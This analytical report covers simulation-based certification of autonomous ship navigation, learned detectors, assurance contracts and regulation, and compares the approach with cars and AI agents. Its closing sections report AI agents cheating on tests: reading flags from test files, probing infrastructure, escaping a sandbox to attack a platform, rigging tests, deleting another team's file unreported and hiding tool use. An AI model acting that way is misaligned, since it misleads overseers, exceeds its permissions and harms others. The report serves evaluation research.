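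The experiment showed that the simulated sensors could keep up with a real ship and supply an assistance system with distances to the lock walls. Bathmann and Hahn did not compare the simulated measurements with real lidar measurements from the same place, so the experiment does not show how realistic they were. A direct check would be to place simulated and real lidars in the same scene and compare what the ship's software detects from each, at several distances and in different weather.

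### Sealed models from several suppliers

A ship's simulator often combines an engine model from one company, a thruster model from another and a hull model from a third. This modular approach is called co-simulation, and Sitorus and colleagues used it in their search for collisions. The Functional Mock-up Interface (FMI) is a standard format for packaging such models. A package lists its inputs and outputs, and the supplier can compile the code so that others can run it but not easily read it.

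Maritime companies set up the Open Simulation Platform to reuse models in this way. DNV's *Simulation Trust Center collaboration platform* is an online service for building and running such combined simulations. In a 2022 pilot, the South Korean research institute KSOE used it to produce evidence for an approval in principle of a virtual test system for a ship's power management. DNV reports that the service protects stored results against tampering. This guards against a developer deleting bad runs, but not against errors in the model itself.

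An assessor can give a sealed model any inputs and record its outputs. Without access to the code, the assessor can command a hard turn and compare the track with a sea trial, or try extreme values to see whether the results remain plausible. But the assessor cannot see which physical effects the supplier left out, or whether the supplier adjusted the model to fit the same trial it now offers as validation. The supplier has to disclose both. DNV helps by expecting a specification to state the model's assumptions, accuracy and valid range of inputs, and how the model will report that it is operating outside that range.

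A simulator can be wrong even when each of its components works correctly. Suppose the weather model outputs the direction the waves come from, but the hull model treats it as the direction they are travelling in. Each model can pass its own tests, but together they put the waves on the wrong side of the ship. Timing can also cause errors. If the models exchange data once a second and the ship turns at 3 degrees per second, the autopilot may receive an old heading that is off by 3 degrees. DNV's SeaCo project is working on standard environmental models, conversions between coordinate systems and more accurate coupling. ABS advises verifying and validating the combined simulation as well as each component.

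The assessor may also be unable to see inside the navigation software. DNV treats the control system as a black box in hardware-in-the-loop tests, according to its *HIL testing*. If a simulated ship hits another, the assessor may not be able to tell whether the navigation software or a component of the simulator caused the collision. Suppliers would have to examine their own parts, and each has a reason to blame another.

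### A real ship among simulated ones

Replacing part of the simulation with a real ship removes some of these doubts. In *Mixed Reality Testing for Maritime Vessels* (2025), Piotrowski, Bokern and Steidel installed a market-ready navigation product on Sally and had it avoid a simulated ship. Sally's instruments sent its movements to the simulator, which sent back radar tracks and AIS messages for the simulated ship. Real water, wind and machinery determined how Sally responded, and a collision with the simulated ship could not hurt anyone.

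The two ships approached head-on, so both should have turned clearly to starboard. In one run the simulated ship held its course, and in another it turned away as COLREG requires. Both times, the product started to avoid it, tried to return to its route while the danger remained, and then reversed its decision again. Sally made one full circle in the first run and two in the second. Piotrowski and colleagues conclude that the product did not meet the requirements.

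The tracks support that conclusion better than the turn rates, which reach nearly 350 degrees per second. No ship can turn that fast, so there is probably an error in how the rates were measured or calculated. An encounter with a real boat at a safe distance would be a useful control, because faulty simulated radar tracks could also make the product indecisive.

The connection itself worked well. The simulator's copy of Sally was on average 0.34 metres from Sally's real position, and the data took about 273 milliseconds to arrive and be processed. Two ships closing at 20 knots get less than 3 metres closer in that time, which is negligible in open water but might matter when docking.

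These tests still did not cover Sally's own radar, because the simulator supplied finished tracks instead of radar images. They also run in real time, so they cannot replace thousands of computer runs. Their best use may be to repeat a selection of those runs, including some the software barely passed. If Sally behaves differently from its fully simulated counterpart, the assessor has found an error in the hull model or in the connections on board. It is unclear whether these tests count towards the full-scale tests that the MASS Code requires.

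### Certifying a vendor's simulator

Many vendors use their own simulators to develop control software. Using the same simulator for approval saves work, but a vendor who misunderstands how a ship behaves may build the same mistake into both the software and the simulator. Tests in that simulator would then not reveal the mistake.

The thruster manufacturer Brunvoll initiated the SEAOPS project, in which DNV set out to develop both a method for validating and certifying vendors' simulators and a tool for large-scale automatic testing. DNV's *Integrating propulsion and navigation systems* describes the test case, a fishing vessel named Geir whose new control system chooses course and speed while the crew sets a long line of hooks. According to DNV's *Proving the case for simulation-based testing*, the control system can run in the vendor's cloud while the vessel simulation runs in DNV's, so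 that testers can run many copies at once.

DNV reports that it has developed the certification method, but its account gives no criteria, such as how closely a vendor's simulator must match the ship. The pilot covered line-setting, not encounters with other ships. The pilot is therefore better evidence that DNV can connect and run such tests than that it can tell a good collision avoidance simulator from a bad one.

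DNV already issues statements of compliance for training simulators. These can cover hydrodynamic ship models, so that experience should help with checking how the simulated hull behaves. But a simulator that is good enough for training may not be good enough for testing detection software. A trainee can learn from radar images that look convincing, while the software may react to details no person would notice.

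### When there are no data for the dangerous cases

The most serious objection to validating a simulator is that the process is circular. Engineers validate the simulator with data from ordinary conditions, but certifiers need it for rare and dangerous ones. If they had enough data from those conditions to validate the simulator, they would have much less need to simulate them.

Gavrilin's work shows why agreement in ordinary conditions may not be enough. He found that different sets of model coefficients could fit a ship about equally well. An invented example shows what can follow. Let δ be the rudder angle in degrees, and suppose two models predict a small vessel's rate of turn, in degrees per second, as

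r = 0.1δ and r = 0.102δ − 0.00004δ³

At 10 degrees of rudder the two models give 1.00 and 0.98, a difference that would be too small to detect given the variation between sea trials. At 35 degrees they give 3.5 and about 1.9. Data from gentle turns therefore cannot show which model is right about an emergency. The problem gets worse when adaptive stress testing pushes the runs towards extremes, because it may find failures that occur only in the simulator.

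The hull model can be tested for near-collisions without staging one. Water responds to a ship's movements in the same way whether or not another ship is nearby, unless the two are so close that their flows interact. A crew can therefore make the same hard turn on an empty stretch of sea, and one trial at 35 degrees would decide between the two models above. The trials should cover the most extreme movements that occur in the simulated encounters, including turns in rough water.

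If some conditions are too dangerous to test even in an empty sea, developers can test the software in simulation with every model that fits the available data, and count a pass only if it passes with all of them. This protects against differences between the models, but not against an effect that they all leave out.

A simulator does not have to be fully validated to find faults. When a simulated encounter ends in a collision, engineers can examine the cause and perhaps reproduce it in a mixed-reality test. If the simulator was wrong, they have lost some time. This justifies simulating extreme conditions, but finding no faults there does not prove that the ship is safe. NAFEMS, an association for engineers who use simulation, holds that simulation can safely replace physical tests only where the underlying physics is well understood and the methods have passed rigorous checks.

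Hull models come closest to meeting that standard. The physics of radar and light is also well understood, but the variety of boats, waves, rain and glare makes a complete sensor model much harder to build and check. Models of other crews' behaviour are the weakest, because no physical law determines how a tired skipper will respond to an uncrewed ship, and traffic records contain few such encounters.

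An assessor can show these differences by asking how many runs stayed within the conditions for which each part of the simulator has been validated. Suppose 14,000 of 20,000 clean runs did. If the testers drew the runs in realistic proportions, the 3/n limit for encounters in those conditions is about 1 in 4,700, subject to the simulator's remaining errors. The other 6,000 runs give no comparable limit, so the applicant would need to carry out further trials for the conditions they cover or narrow the operational envelope to exclude them.

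## Learned components and the assurance case

Cameras and other sensors are among the hardest parts of a ship to simulate, and developers most often use learned components there, whose behaviour comes from training on data. A reviewer can read a written rule such as "turn at least 30 degrees" and object to it, but can learn almost nothing from reading the millions of numbers in a trained network. The safety argument therefore has to rest on what the component does and how the rest of the ship handles its errors.

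### Where ships use learning in 2026

Most learned software in ship navigation detects and classifies objects. In August 2026 SEA.AI agreed to add its image recognition, which picks out vessels, buoys, debris and people in the water, to an Anschütz navigation suite. According to MarineLink's *SEA.AI, Anschütz to Integrate Machine Vision into Autonomics Navigation Suite* (2026), collision avoidance still relies mainly on radar, electronic charts and AIS, and the cameras help detect targets these can miss, such as small, low ones. In October, Bylett (2026) reported in *Orca AI brings a sharper eye to berthing* that Orca AI had launched a berthing aid with Samsung Heavy Industries, also for situational awareness. Reiner (2026), in *AI at Sea*, reports that AI has also moved from trials into use in voyage planning, machinery monitoring and bridge decision support, and asks where the evidence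 does not yet support the marketing.

Learned collision avoidance is mostly a research subject. Krasowski and Althoff's work on the open sea, for example, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which manoeuvres earn the most reward. Glomsrud, Kemna and colleagues noted in *Modular assurance of an Autonomous Ferry using Contract-Based Design* (2024) that researchers were working on navigation systems trained end to end, from sensor data to steering, but that most products coming to market were modular. The announcements of 2026 fit that description but don't prove it, because a company can sell a collision avoidance system without disclosing whether its planner was trained or follows written rules.

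### How wrong may the detector be?

No developer can show that a detector never makes mistakes. The modular strategy is to set a limit on its mistakes and then show that the rest of the ship tolerates anything within that limit. If the collision avoidance system still passes other ships safely when their reported positions are up to 10 metres off, the detector only has to be accurate to 10 metres. An assessor can check that accuracy without understanding how the network calculates positions.

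Løvoll, Karolius and colleagues (2025) derived such a limit in *Leveraging Collision Avoidance Robustness to Establish Situational Awareness Requirements*, using their simulator, which adds errors to a target ship's true position. In the simulations, a ferry has to avoid a target that sails straight on. The errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. They increased σ in steps and ran 1,000 simulations at each step, recording how closely the ships passed and how often the ferry changed course by more than 10 degrees, since manoeuvres should be few and clear under COLREG.

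| Average result | Head-on | Crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Passing distance without errors | 374 m | 358 m |
| Passing distance with errors | About 365 m when σ exceeds 15 m | About 330 m when σ is 8 m or more |
| Large course changes without errors | About 3 | About 7 |
| Effect of errors on course changes | More when σ exceeds 9 m | A stronger increase than in the head-on case |

The results imply that if a certifier wanted this ferry to pass at 340 metres or more, on average, in the crossing, σ would have to stay below 8 metres.

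But average distance is a weak basis for a requirement, because the closest few passes out of 1,000 matter more. The average also hardly falls further once σ exceeds 8 metres, even though the results of individual runs become more scattered. Even with perfect information, the ferry made about seven large course changes during the crossing. Løvoll and colleagues think this probably reflects a weakness in the algorithm they chose, and better sensors would not fix it.

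The limit also applies to only one planner. In Patil and colleagues' simulated rainstorm, radar errors made the own ship pass further from other ships, but here position errors made it pass closer. A company that replaces its planner therefore has to derive the limit again, even if it keeps the same cameras.

The simulator can also add a constant bias, and its tracker smooths noisy positions and predicts the movement of ships that briefly disappear. But in the published results, Løvoll and colleagues varied only the random noise, which they didn't base on measurements from real sensors. They tested two situations in calm, open water and left concrete requirements to later work. The results also don't cover a detector's most dangerous mistake, missing a boat altogether.

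### Contracts between modules

Contract-based design turns an accuracy limit into an obligation. A contract states what a module guarantees as long as certain assumptions hold. Engineers in other fields were already using such contracts when Glomsrud and colleagues, from DNV, the company Zeabuz and NTNU, wrote them for an autonomous passenger ferry. The ferry follows a fixed path and avoids obstacles by changing speed. The contract for the ferry as a whole guarantees a safe minimum distance from obstacles.

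| Module | What it assumes | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Person responsible for the ferry | – | A valid route and a safe minimum distance in the settings |
| Situational awareness | Certain properties and behaviour of obstacles at this location | The position, speed, heading and course of the obstacles and the ferry, to an agreed accuracy |
| Motion planner | Valid settings, data on the ferry and all obstacles to the agreed accuracy, and accurate manoeuvring | A next command that keeps the ferry safe, allowing for the other modules' errors |
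| Dynamic positioning | A command from the planner | Movement to the commanded position and speed, to an agreed accuracy |

Glomsrud and colleagues used STPA to find out what the planner depends on. They considered what would happen if it gave no command, ordered the wrong speed or sent the ferry to the wrong position, then traced each case to its causes. Causes outside the planner became assumptions in its contract.

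An assessor can then check that each module's guarantees meet its neighbours' requirements. Suppose the planner tolerates position errors of up to 10 metres and the situational awareness module guarantees errors of no more than 6. If a cheaper camera raises the guaranteed limit to 12 metres, the contracts are no longer compatible, and the developer knows this before simulating any encounters. The ferry's published contracts require "minimum (agreed) accuracy" without giving a figure, which an experiment like Løvoll and colleagues' could supply.

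A learned detector complicates the contract because its guarantee can only be statistical, such as a position error within 10 metres 99.9% of the time. Its errors may cluster, as when low sun blinds a camera for several minutes, so the contract has to limit how long they last as well as how often they occur. It also needs a limit on missed boats, because a boat that the detector never detects has no position error to measure.

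### One branch of an assurance case

An assurance case arranges claims like these into an argument and backs each with evidence. Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024), in *AI and Functional safety*, compare this to arguing before a court. The table shows one branch of such an argument, from the ferry down to its learned detector. The top claim and the division between modules are based on Glomsrud and colleagues, but the figures and evidence are invented.

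| Claim | Support | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The ferry stays at least 50 metres from every obstacle | The claims below, with a separate branch for accurate manoeuvring | A kind of obstacle that no contract mentions |
| The planner keeps that distance if it knows every obstacle's position to within 10 metres | Simulated crossings with position errors up to and beyond 10 metres | A simulated ferry that stops faster than the real one |
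| The detector reports every boat within 400 metres, to within 10 metres | Recorded crossings past boats that carry satellite receivers, so that their true positions are known | Low sun, or a type of boat missing from the recordings |
| The recordings represent the traffic and weather on the route | A year of traffic counts and weather data | A new kayak rental beside the pier |

Glomsrud and colleagues distinguish three kinds of evidence: observations from trials, simulations or service, insights from examining how a module works inside, and circumstantial evidence about the developer's competence. Insights are the hardest to get for a trained network, so the argument relies heavily on observations.

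Simulation mainly supports the claim about the planner. The contract helps testers design the simulation tests, because each assumption sets a range to test across and the guarantee sets the pass mark. The simulated detector must produce errors as large as the contract allows, because using only a typical detector's errors would leave most of the permitted range untested.

The paper reports no simulation results for the ferry. Researchers were still studying how to turn a contract into a test plan, a grading rule and requirements for the simulator.

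### DNV's practice for systems that use AI

DNV's *Assurance of AI-enabled systems* (DNV-RP-0671, 2023) applies the same reasoning beyond ships. It separates an AI component, such as a detector, from the AI-enabled system that contains it. The reason, as Operations Engineer's *Trustworthy and responsible AI* summarises it, is that understanding how a component affects the people who depend on it requires looking at the whole system.

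The effect depends partly on the component's agency, meaning how much authority it has and how far it acts without human supervision. The same boat detector has little agency if it draws a box on an officer's screen and much more if its output makes the ferry stop. DNV does not assume that less agency is always safer, because a component may do a task better or faster than a person.

The practice rests on six principles: attention to stakeholders, argument from evidence, a view of the whole system, effort in proportion to risk, modularity, and assurance throughout the system's life. *Et rammeverk for trygg bruk og kvalitetssikring av KI* (Hafver, 2025), by a DNV researcher, explains that each company carrying out the process produces an assurance module, and that assurance contracts keep the modules consistent. So a camera supplier and a shipyard could each make the argument for its own part.

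The practice sets requirements for the assurance process, which then produces the requirements for the component. It does not set a maximum rate of missed boats, for example. It also does not cover the developer's management systems and work processes, so circumstantial evidence about competence has to come from elsewhere.

When DNV launched the practice, it warned that each new data point could invalidate a conventional certificate, which normally lasts three to five years. This applies to a system that keeps learning in service. A frozen network does not change between updates, but its surroundings do, and its cameras may too. The owner therefore has to keep comparing the network's performance with the evidence in the assurance case, and the developer has to renew that evidence after retraining.

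### The Code's software principles

The provisions of IMO's MASS Code do not mention machine learning or artificial intelligence. The Code is meant to be technology neutral, so chapter 10 applies the same software principles to a trained network as to an ordinary program. Four of these principles are especially hard to apply to learned components. The chapter gives no way to measure these four, but an assessor could propose one.

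| Principle | What the Code asks for | A possible measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability | Staff understand the technology, and others can audit its methods and data sources | How often operators correctly predict the next manoeuvre from the display |
| Robustness | Consistent performance in a variety of circumstances, tested throughout the software's life | The fall in detection rate from clear weather to rain, glare or a dirty lens |
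| Controllability | Operators can check the system and take over in time | Seconds from an alarm to a successful takeover, in trials with several operators |
| Unintended bias | Design and development that prevent it | The distance at which the software first detects each type of boat |

The provision on bias is a single sentence and does not define the term. For a ship, bias would naturally mean uneven performance. A detector trained mostly on white yachts might detect a dark wooden boat much later than a white yacht, and a good average detection rate would hide the difference.

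These measurements would not fully satisfy the principle of explainability, which covers "all decision-making processes". An operator may predict a manoeuvre correctly without knowing why the network chose it. An assessor could reasonably accept documented training data and tested limits for a detector, because the planner that uses its output is still readable. This evidence is harder to accept when the network also chooses the manoeuvre.

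The Code suggests several software standards for more detail. The most relevant is IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems. It grades safety functions by how dependable they must be, from safety integrity level 1 to level 4, the strictest. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence* reports that the 2010 edition does not recommend AI above level 1. This is weaker than a ban, and it applies to AI that corrects faults, not AI that spots boats. The standard therefore gives an assessor a reason for caution but no method for testing a trained network.

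A newer document, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), comes closer. It covers data preparation, the choice of metrics, the limits of test coverage and ways to supervise an AI component. The Code does not cite it, and as a technical report it contains guidance rather than requirements. Technical specifications are meant to follow, but *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which will contain worked examples, was still an ISO/IEC committee draft in April 2026. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin (2024) calls it an open question how to verify and validate machine-learned subsystems in safety-critical use.

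### Errors that arrive together

The modular strategy is only as good as its description of the errors. Løvoll and colleagues' random noise is the easiest kind to tolerate if each measurement is independent, because a tracker can average it away. If n measurements each have standard deviation σ, and any two have correlation ρ, the standard deviation of their average is

σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If each measurement's error has a standard deviation (σ) of 8 metres, averaging 16 measurements reduces it to 2 metres when the errors are independent, but only to 5.8 metres when each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of measurements would only reduce it to 5.7 metres. A planner that passed its tests with independent noise of 8 metres may therefore fail with correlated noise of the same size.

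Errors can also strike several sensors at once. In an invented example, a camera and a radar each miss 1% of small boats. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same boat once in 10,000 times. But suppose most of the misses happen in heavy rain, which falls 2% of the time and makes each sensor miss 40% of boats, while in other weather each misses only 0.2%. Each sensor still misses about 1% overall, but the chance that both miss a boat is now

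0.02 × 0.4² + 0.98 × 0.002² ≈ 0.0032

or about 1 in 310, more than 30 times the independent figure. An assessor who saw only the two overall rates could not tell these cases apart.

The Code covers this problem in general terms. Under its chapter on risk assessment, applicants should consider foreseeable events that affect several systems at once, and rely mainly on independent layers of protection. For a learned detector, that means measuring the sensors' errors together, on the same boats in the same weather, and replaying those errors to the planner with their timing intact. Contracts can then include a joint limit, such as how often all sensors may lose the same boat at once for more than ten seconds. The modular strategy takes more work when errors are correlated, but it can still succeed as long as the developer can record the errors between modules.

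### A ship trained end to end

A system trained end to end has no such place to record them. One network takes in camera images and radar echoes and outputs rudder and engine commands. It may represent other boats internally, but nobody has specified where or in what form, so there is no list of positions to compare with the boats' true positions and no detector for which a contract could set a limit.

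A contract could still cover the whole system, assuming certain waters, traffic and weather and guaranteeing a minimum distance from obstacles. Simulated encounters could test this guarantee, and the statistical limits on failure rates apply to a trained network as well as to a written program. But the simulator must now produce realistic raw images and echoes, which are much harder to validate than lists of positions. A failed run also gives less information, since the assessor cannot tell whether the network failed to detect the boat or detected it and responded badly. And after retraining, the developer can't retest just one module and keep the evidence for the others.

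Developers could train the network to produce a map of nearby ships alongside its commands. The map would help an operator, but it would restore the missing boundary only if the commands depended on it. A tester could remove a boat from the simulated images and check that both the map and the manoeuvre change. If the network sometimes steers around a boat that its map leaves out, the map's accuracy is weak evidence of the ship's safety.

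The Code is meant to be technology-neutral, but an end-to-end system would also struggle to comply with its navigation chapter. The chapter treats situational awareness and collision avoidance as separate functions, and under it the navigation system should make its information and "all analysis" accessible as necessary. The flag administration may agree to waive chapters in that part of the Code, but the applicant would then need other evidence to replace what separate modules would have supplied.

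### What an independent monitor can restore

A developer might reply that the boundary can go outside the network. Myklebust and colleagues adapt an arrangement from the ISO/IEC report in which a supervisory component compares the learned function's output with a safe range, and can restrict that output or hand over to a simpler backup system. The supervisory component only has to recognise a dangerous manoeuvre, not find the best one, so engineers could write it as a conventional program and verify it thoroughly. Krasowski and Althoff's research system similarly uses a verifier to remove manoeuvres that would break their formal traffic rules before the learned part chooses among the rest.

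The Code similarly requires that an independent function or a human operator be able to supervise the software that monitors the ship's stability. For navigation, the Code calls for an independent override and another safe way to operate the ship if the system fails, but it does not specifically require an automatic monitor.

A monitor works best against dangers that it can detect without the learned component. With a chart and a satellite position, it can veto a turn towards a reef, whatever the learned component outputs. Radar and AIS let it do much the same for large ships. A low wooden boat is harder to detect because it may be visible only to the cameras. A monitor that uses the same learned detector as the navigation system can miss the boat when that system does, and one that relies on radar alone may miss the boats that the developer added cameras to find.

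The monitor also has to act early enough. Suppose a ferry making 12 knots approaches a drifting wooden boat, and the monitor needs 10 seconds to confirm the danger and the ferry another minute to get clear. The ferry covers about 430 metres in that time. If its radar can reliably detect the boat only within 300 metres, the monitor will act too late. At 8 knots the distance falls to about 290 metres, so the monitor would act just in time, provided the ferry still gets clear within a minute. The developer could therefore keep the end-to-end system and base the safety argument for small boats on the monitor's contract, but the ferry would have to sail slowly enough to get clear after its radar detects a boat.

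## Applying the method where the environment is open-ended

The tests described so far rely on conditions at sea at least as much as on anything inside the software. Even a ferry steered by one large neural network crosses charted water, meets boats that obey the laws of motion, and sails under rules that other crews have learned. The tests depend on four premises, none of which holds perfectly even for ships.

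| Premise | What ship testers do with it | Where it is weak even at sea |
|---|---|---|
| Testers can state the environment's limits, and the system can detect them | Define an operational envelope and fallback states | A faulty sensor may overstate visibility |
| A list of parameters describes each situation | Generate encounters from bearings, speeds and times | The list may leave out tow lines |
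| Agreed rules determine good conduct | Grade each run against COLREG | Encounters with three ships |
| Engineers can check the simulator against measurements | Compare simulated turns with sea trials | Rare mistakes by other crews |

Another field can borrow a practice from ship certification only to the extent that its own environment meets the assumptions behind that practice. Automated cars come close to ships in this respect, but language-model agents mostly don't. In these agents, a language model chooses an action, such as running a command or sending an email, reads the result, and chooses again until it stops or someone stops it.

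### Automated cars

The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted two parallel sets of rules on automated driving systems on 24 June 2026. One is a global technical regulation, which the United States, China, the European Union and nine other parties voted for. The other, draft UN Regulation No. 185, provides for countries to recognise each other's approvals and is not yet final. Governments have six months to object, according to a notification by the United Nations (2026), and the forum's committee only submitted the text on 28 July. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027 as the effective date.

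The session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* record a co-chair of the drafting group explaining that both texts depend more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on pass/fail criteria. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* describes the safety benchmark as a "competent and careful human driver". This is more definite than the MASS Code's "conventional ship" because it excludes careless drivers, but it still contains no number.

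A car's limits resemble a ship's and cover roads, speeds, weather and daylight. Its fallback is usually simpler because a stopped car doesn't drift as a ship can, although stopping in a motorway lane is also dangerous.

Regulators have also begun to list the parameters. The EU's law on fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, sets them for traffic scenarios. Such lists remain incomplete, as a debate about animals shows. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that one group wanted the UN rules to count animals as road users, and that some experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects. The experts postponed the decision, but an annex already describes animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists.

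Traffic law provides the rules for evaluating automated driving, as COLREG does for ships, and is often more specific. A Chinese test method presented to the UN working group has 12 core driving tasks and 398 evaluation criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Traffic laws differ between countries, so a manufacturer needs a different evaluator for each country, whereas COLREG applies to ships everywhere.

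The car rules set stricter requirements for simulators than the MASS Code does. UN News (2026) reported that virtual test tools must meet credibility criteria. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a late amendment also requires manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. Annex 1 of the MASS Code requires neither. The earlier UN Regulation No. 171 on driver assistance also has an annex on the credibility of virtual toolchains (EUR-Lex).

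An assessor may confirm the manufacturer's results with further tests, including virtual ones. Under proposed guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, these tests should stay within the toolchain's capability, but the assessor may choose scenarios at the edge of the operational design domain or outside it. These conditions can conflict because a toolchain validated inside the domain may be inaccurate outside it. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary of the draft by the law firm Sidley, says that authorities may also demand demonstrations and audits.

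All four premises therefore hold about as well for cars as for ships. That doesn't make any particular car safe. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the international motoring federation FIA, calls the rules a beginning rather than a definitive validation of the technology.

### Limits made of words

An autonomous ship can measure wind and visibility and compare them with its operating envelope. An AI agent's limits concern which systems it may use, whose data it may change and which methods are legitimate, and developers often state these limits only in the agent's instructions.

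Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested how well instructions limit what AI agents do. He gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three versions of the prompt, and auditors examined all 1,518 runs. In each task the agent had to find a "flag", a piece of text that proves it broke into the target. Some agents instead searched the internet for published solutions or read the flag from the test's own files. Under the strictest prompt, which listed forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant failure, the rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and some of the cheating shifted from web searches to probing the test infrastructure.

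A technical barrier is closer to a real limit, but it can also fail. Faisal (2026) recounts in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from a sandbox that was supposed to be offline and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents in a British evaluation took unauthorised actions online. Unlike ship testers, agent testers have to ask whether the system they are testing will leave the test environment, because an agent that reaches the grading program or the outside world can spoil the result and cause real harm.

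### Situations without coordinates

Testers can still vary an agent's situation systematically. *When agents prefer hacking to failure* describes 24 versions of a sorting task that differed in the threats made to the agent, the difficulty of the task and whether the prompt prohibited cheating. When the task was impossible, the four models often rigged the tests, even if the prompt forbade it.

Like DNV's 55 encounters, such a set can expose a combination that developers forgot. But its settings are categories, with no measurable distance between them. A tester who sees a ship turn to starboard for a target at 50 degrees and to port for one at 60 degrees can try 55 degrees, but there is no midpoint between a threat and no threat, or between two wordings of a ban. The order of the settings may not help either, because in Kouremetis's experiment stricter prompts reduced cheating on average but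 increased it in four models. Methods that fill a parameter space, or predict the result of one test from its neighbours, are therefore of little use here.

### What 25 scenarios support

The AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its safety tests, on 1 December 2026. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan has tested 20 models. According to Faisal, the scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times.

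Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring program, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
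| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The large differences are convincing. Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate is well above the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, which runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so Gemini 3.8 Flash clearly cheats more in these scenarios. Gemini 4 Neon's rate of 8.0% is just outside that interval and is itself uncertain, so it is much less certain that Gemini 4 Neon cheats more than Claude Opus 5.5. Developers can also study each recorded case and try to correct its cause.

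None of these rates predicts how often an agent will cheat in an office, because Gray Swan's researchers wrote the scenarios rather than drawing them at random from real work. Even a random sample of 25 would be small, and repeating a scenario shows how much the agent's behaviour varies but adds no new situation. If a model never cheated in 25 randomly drawn scenarios, then by the 3/n rule it could still cheat reliably in up to about 12% of all scenarios. Lowering that limit to 1 in 1,000 would take 3,000 scenarios without cheating.

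The average can also hide a concentrated fault. A score of 0.8% could mean that the agent cheats in 0.8% of runs in every scenario, or in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. If a company's work resembled that one scenario, the agent would cheat in 20% of its runs there. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, which helps, but one environment may contain several scenarios.

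To claim coverage, Gray Swan would first have to describe the range of tasks it means to cover. If it chose five features, such as the agent's permissions, the kind of shortcut available and who the shortcut would harm, with four possible values each, there would be 1,024 combinations. As few as 16 well-chosen scenarios could include every *pair* of values, so a set of 25 could support a modest coverage claim if its designers had planned it that way. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data, but it could still publish a table of each scenario's features without revealing the scenarios.

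Complaints from users could show which features are missing. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents. An automatic classifier labelled 43.4% of them as overeagerness, 17.2% as destructive actions and only 6.0% as reward hacking, the usual term for cheating of this kind. The reports are unverified, and nobody knows how many hours agents worked without incident, so a failure rate can't be calculated from them. They can still be used as a source of scenarios, as accident reports are at sea.

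Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, so it has a milder form of the classification societies' conflict of interest.

### Who decides what counts as cheating?

An evaluator can use COLREG to grade a manoeuvre that nobody has seen before. For agents, the evaluator has no equivalent set of rules, only the user's instructions, the company's policies and the interests of people affected, such as the team that lost its file.

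A chess experiment by Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, shows that a model's behavior can depend on how one phrase in the prompt is defined. OpenAI's Astra was given a prompt describing the test as a measure of "your ability to play chess", and a strong chess program was available in its environment. Astra used the program in all 20 games without ever disclosing it, winning 19 and drawing one. Hoang then added a definition of "own ability" as what the model could work out for itself. In five further games, Astra didn't use the program, and lost.

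Five games is a small sample, but chance is very unlikely to explain such a reversal. Hoang argues that a model trained to use tools could reasonably have treated the program as part of its ability. Its failure to report the program is harder to excuse. An evaluator would therefore do better to grade the tool use separately from the failure to report it, much as a ship evaluator separates safety from compliance.

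Even when the rule is clear, a program has to recognise violations. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways to detect cheating on programming problems and verified each against human review: hidden tests, a check for edits to the test files, and a language model acting as judge. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and hidden tests improved detection only slightly. This is encouraging for clear violations such as editing the test files, but a certifier most needs an agreed rule in the ambiguous cases.

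A high rate of agreement with people can also mislead when cheating is rare. Suppose agents cheat in 80 of 10,000 runs, and a judge catches 72 of these but wrongly flags 1% of the honest runs, or 99. The judge agrees with human reviewers 98.9% of the time, but its flags give a cheating rate of 1.7%, about twice the true figure. A judge that never flagged anything would agree with the reviewers 99.2% of the time. A certifier therefore needs separate rates for missed cheating and false alarms, and for cheating rates near 0.8%, people should check every flagged run.

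An audit can also change how capable the agents appear. In Kouremetis's experiment, agents given no instruction against cheating passed 41.5% of the tasks, but only 26.1% without cheating. Earlier audits had found far less cheating. NIST, the US standards institute, identified four cases in which agents solved problems from the Cybench test set by finding answers online. Three involved GPT-5 and one involved o3. The audits covered different models and runs, so the gap does not show that NIST missed most of the cheating.

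### Simulated and real work

An agent's environment is easier to simulate than a ship's in one important respect. A tester can give an agent a full copy of a company's code and the same tools that its programmers use. The copied files behave exactly like the originals, so the simulation doesn't need an approximation, such as a hull model, that could be wrong.

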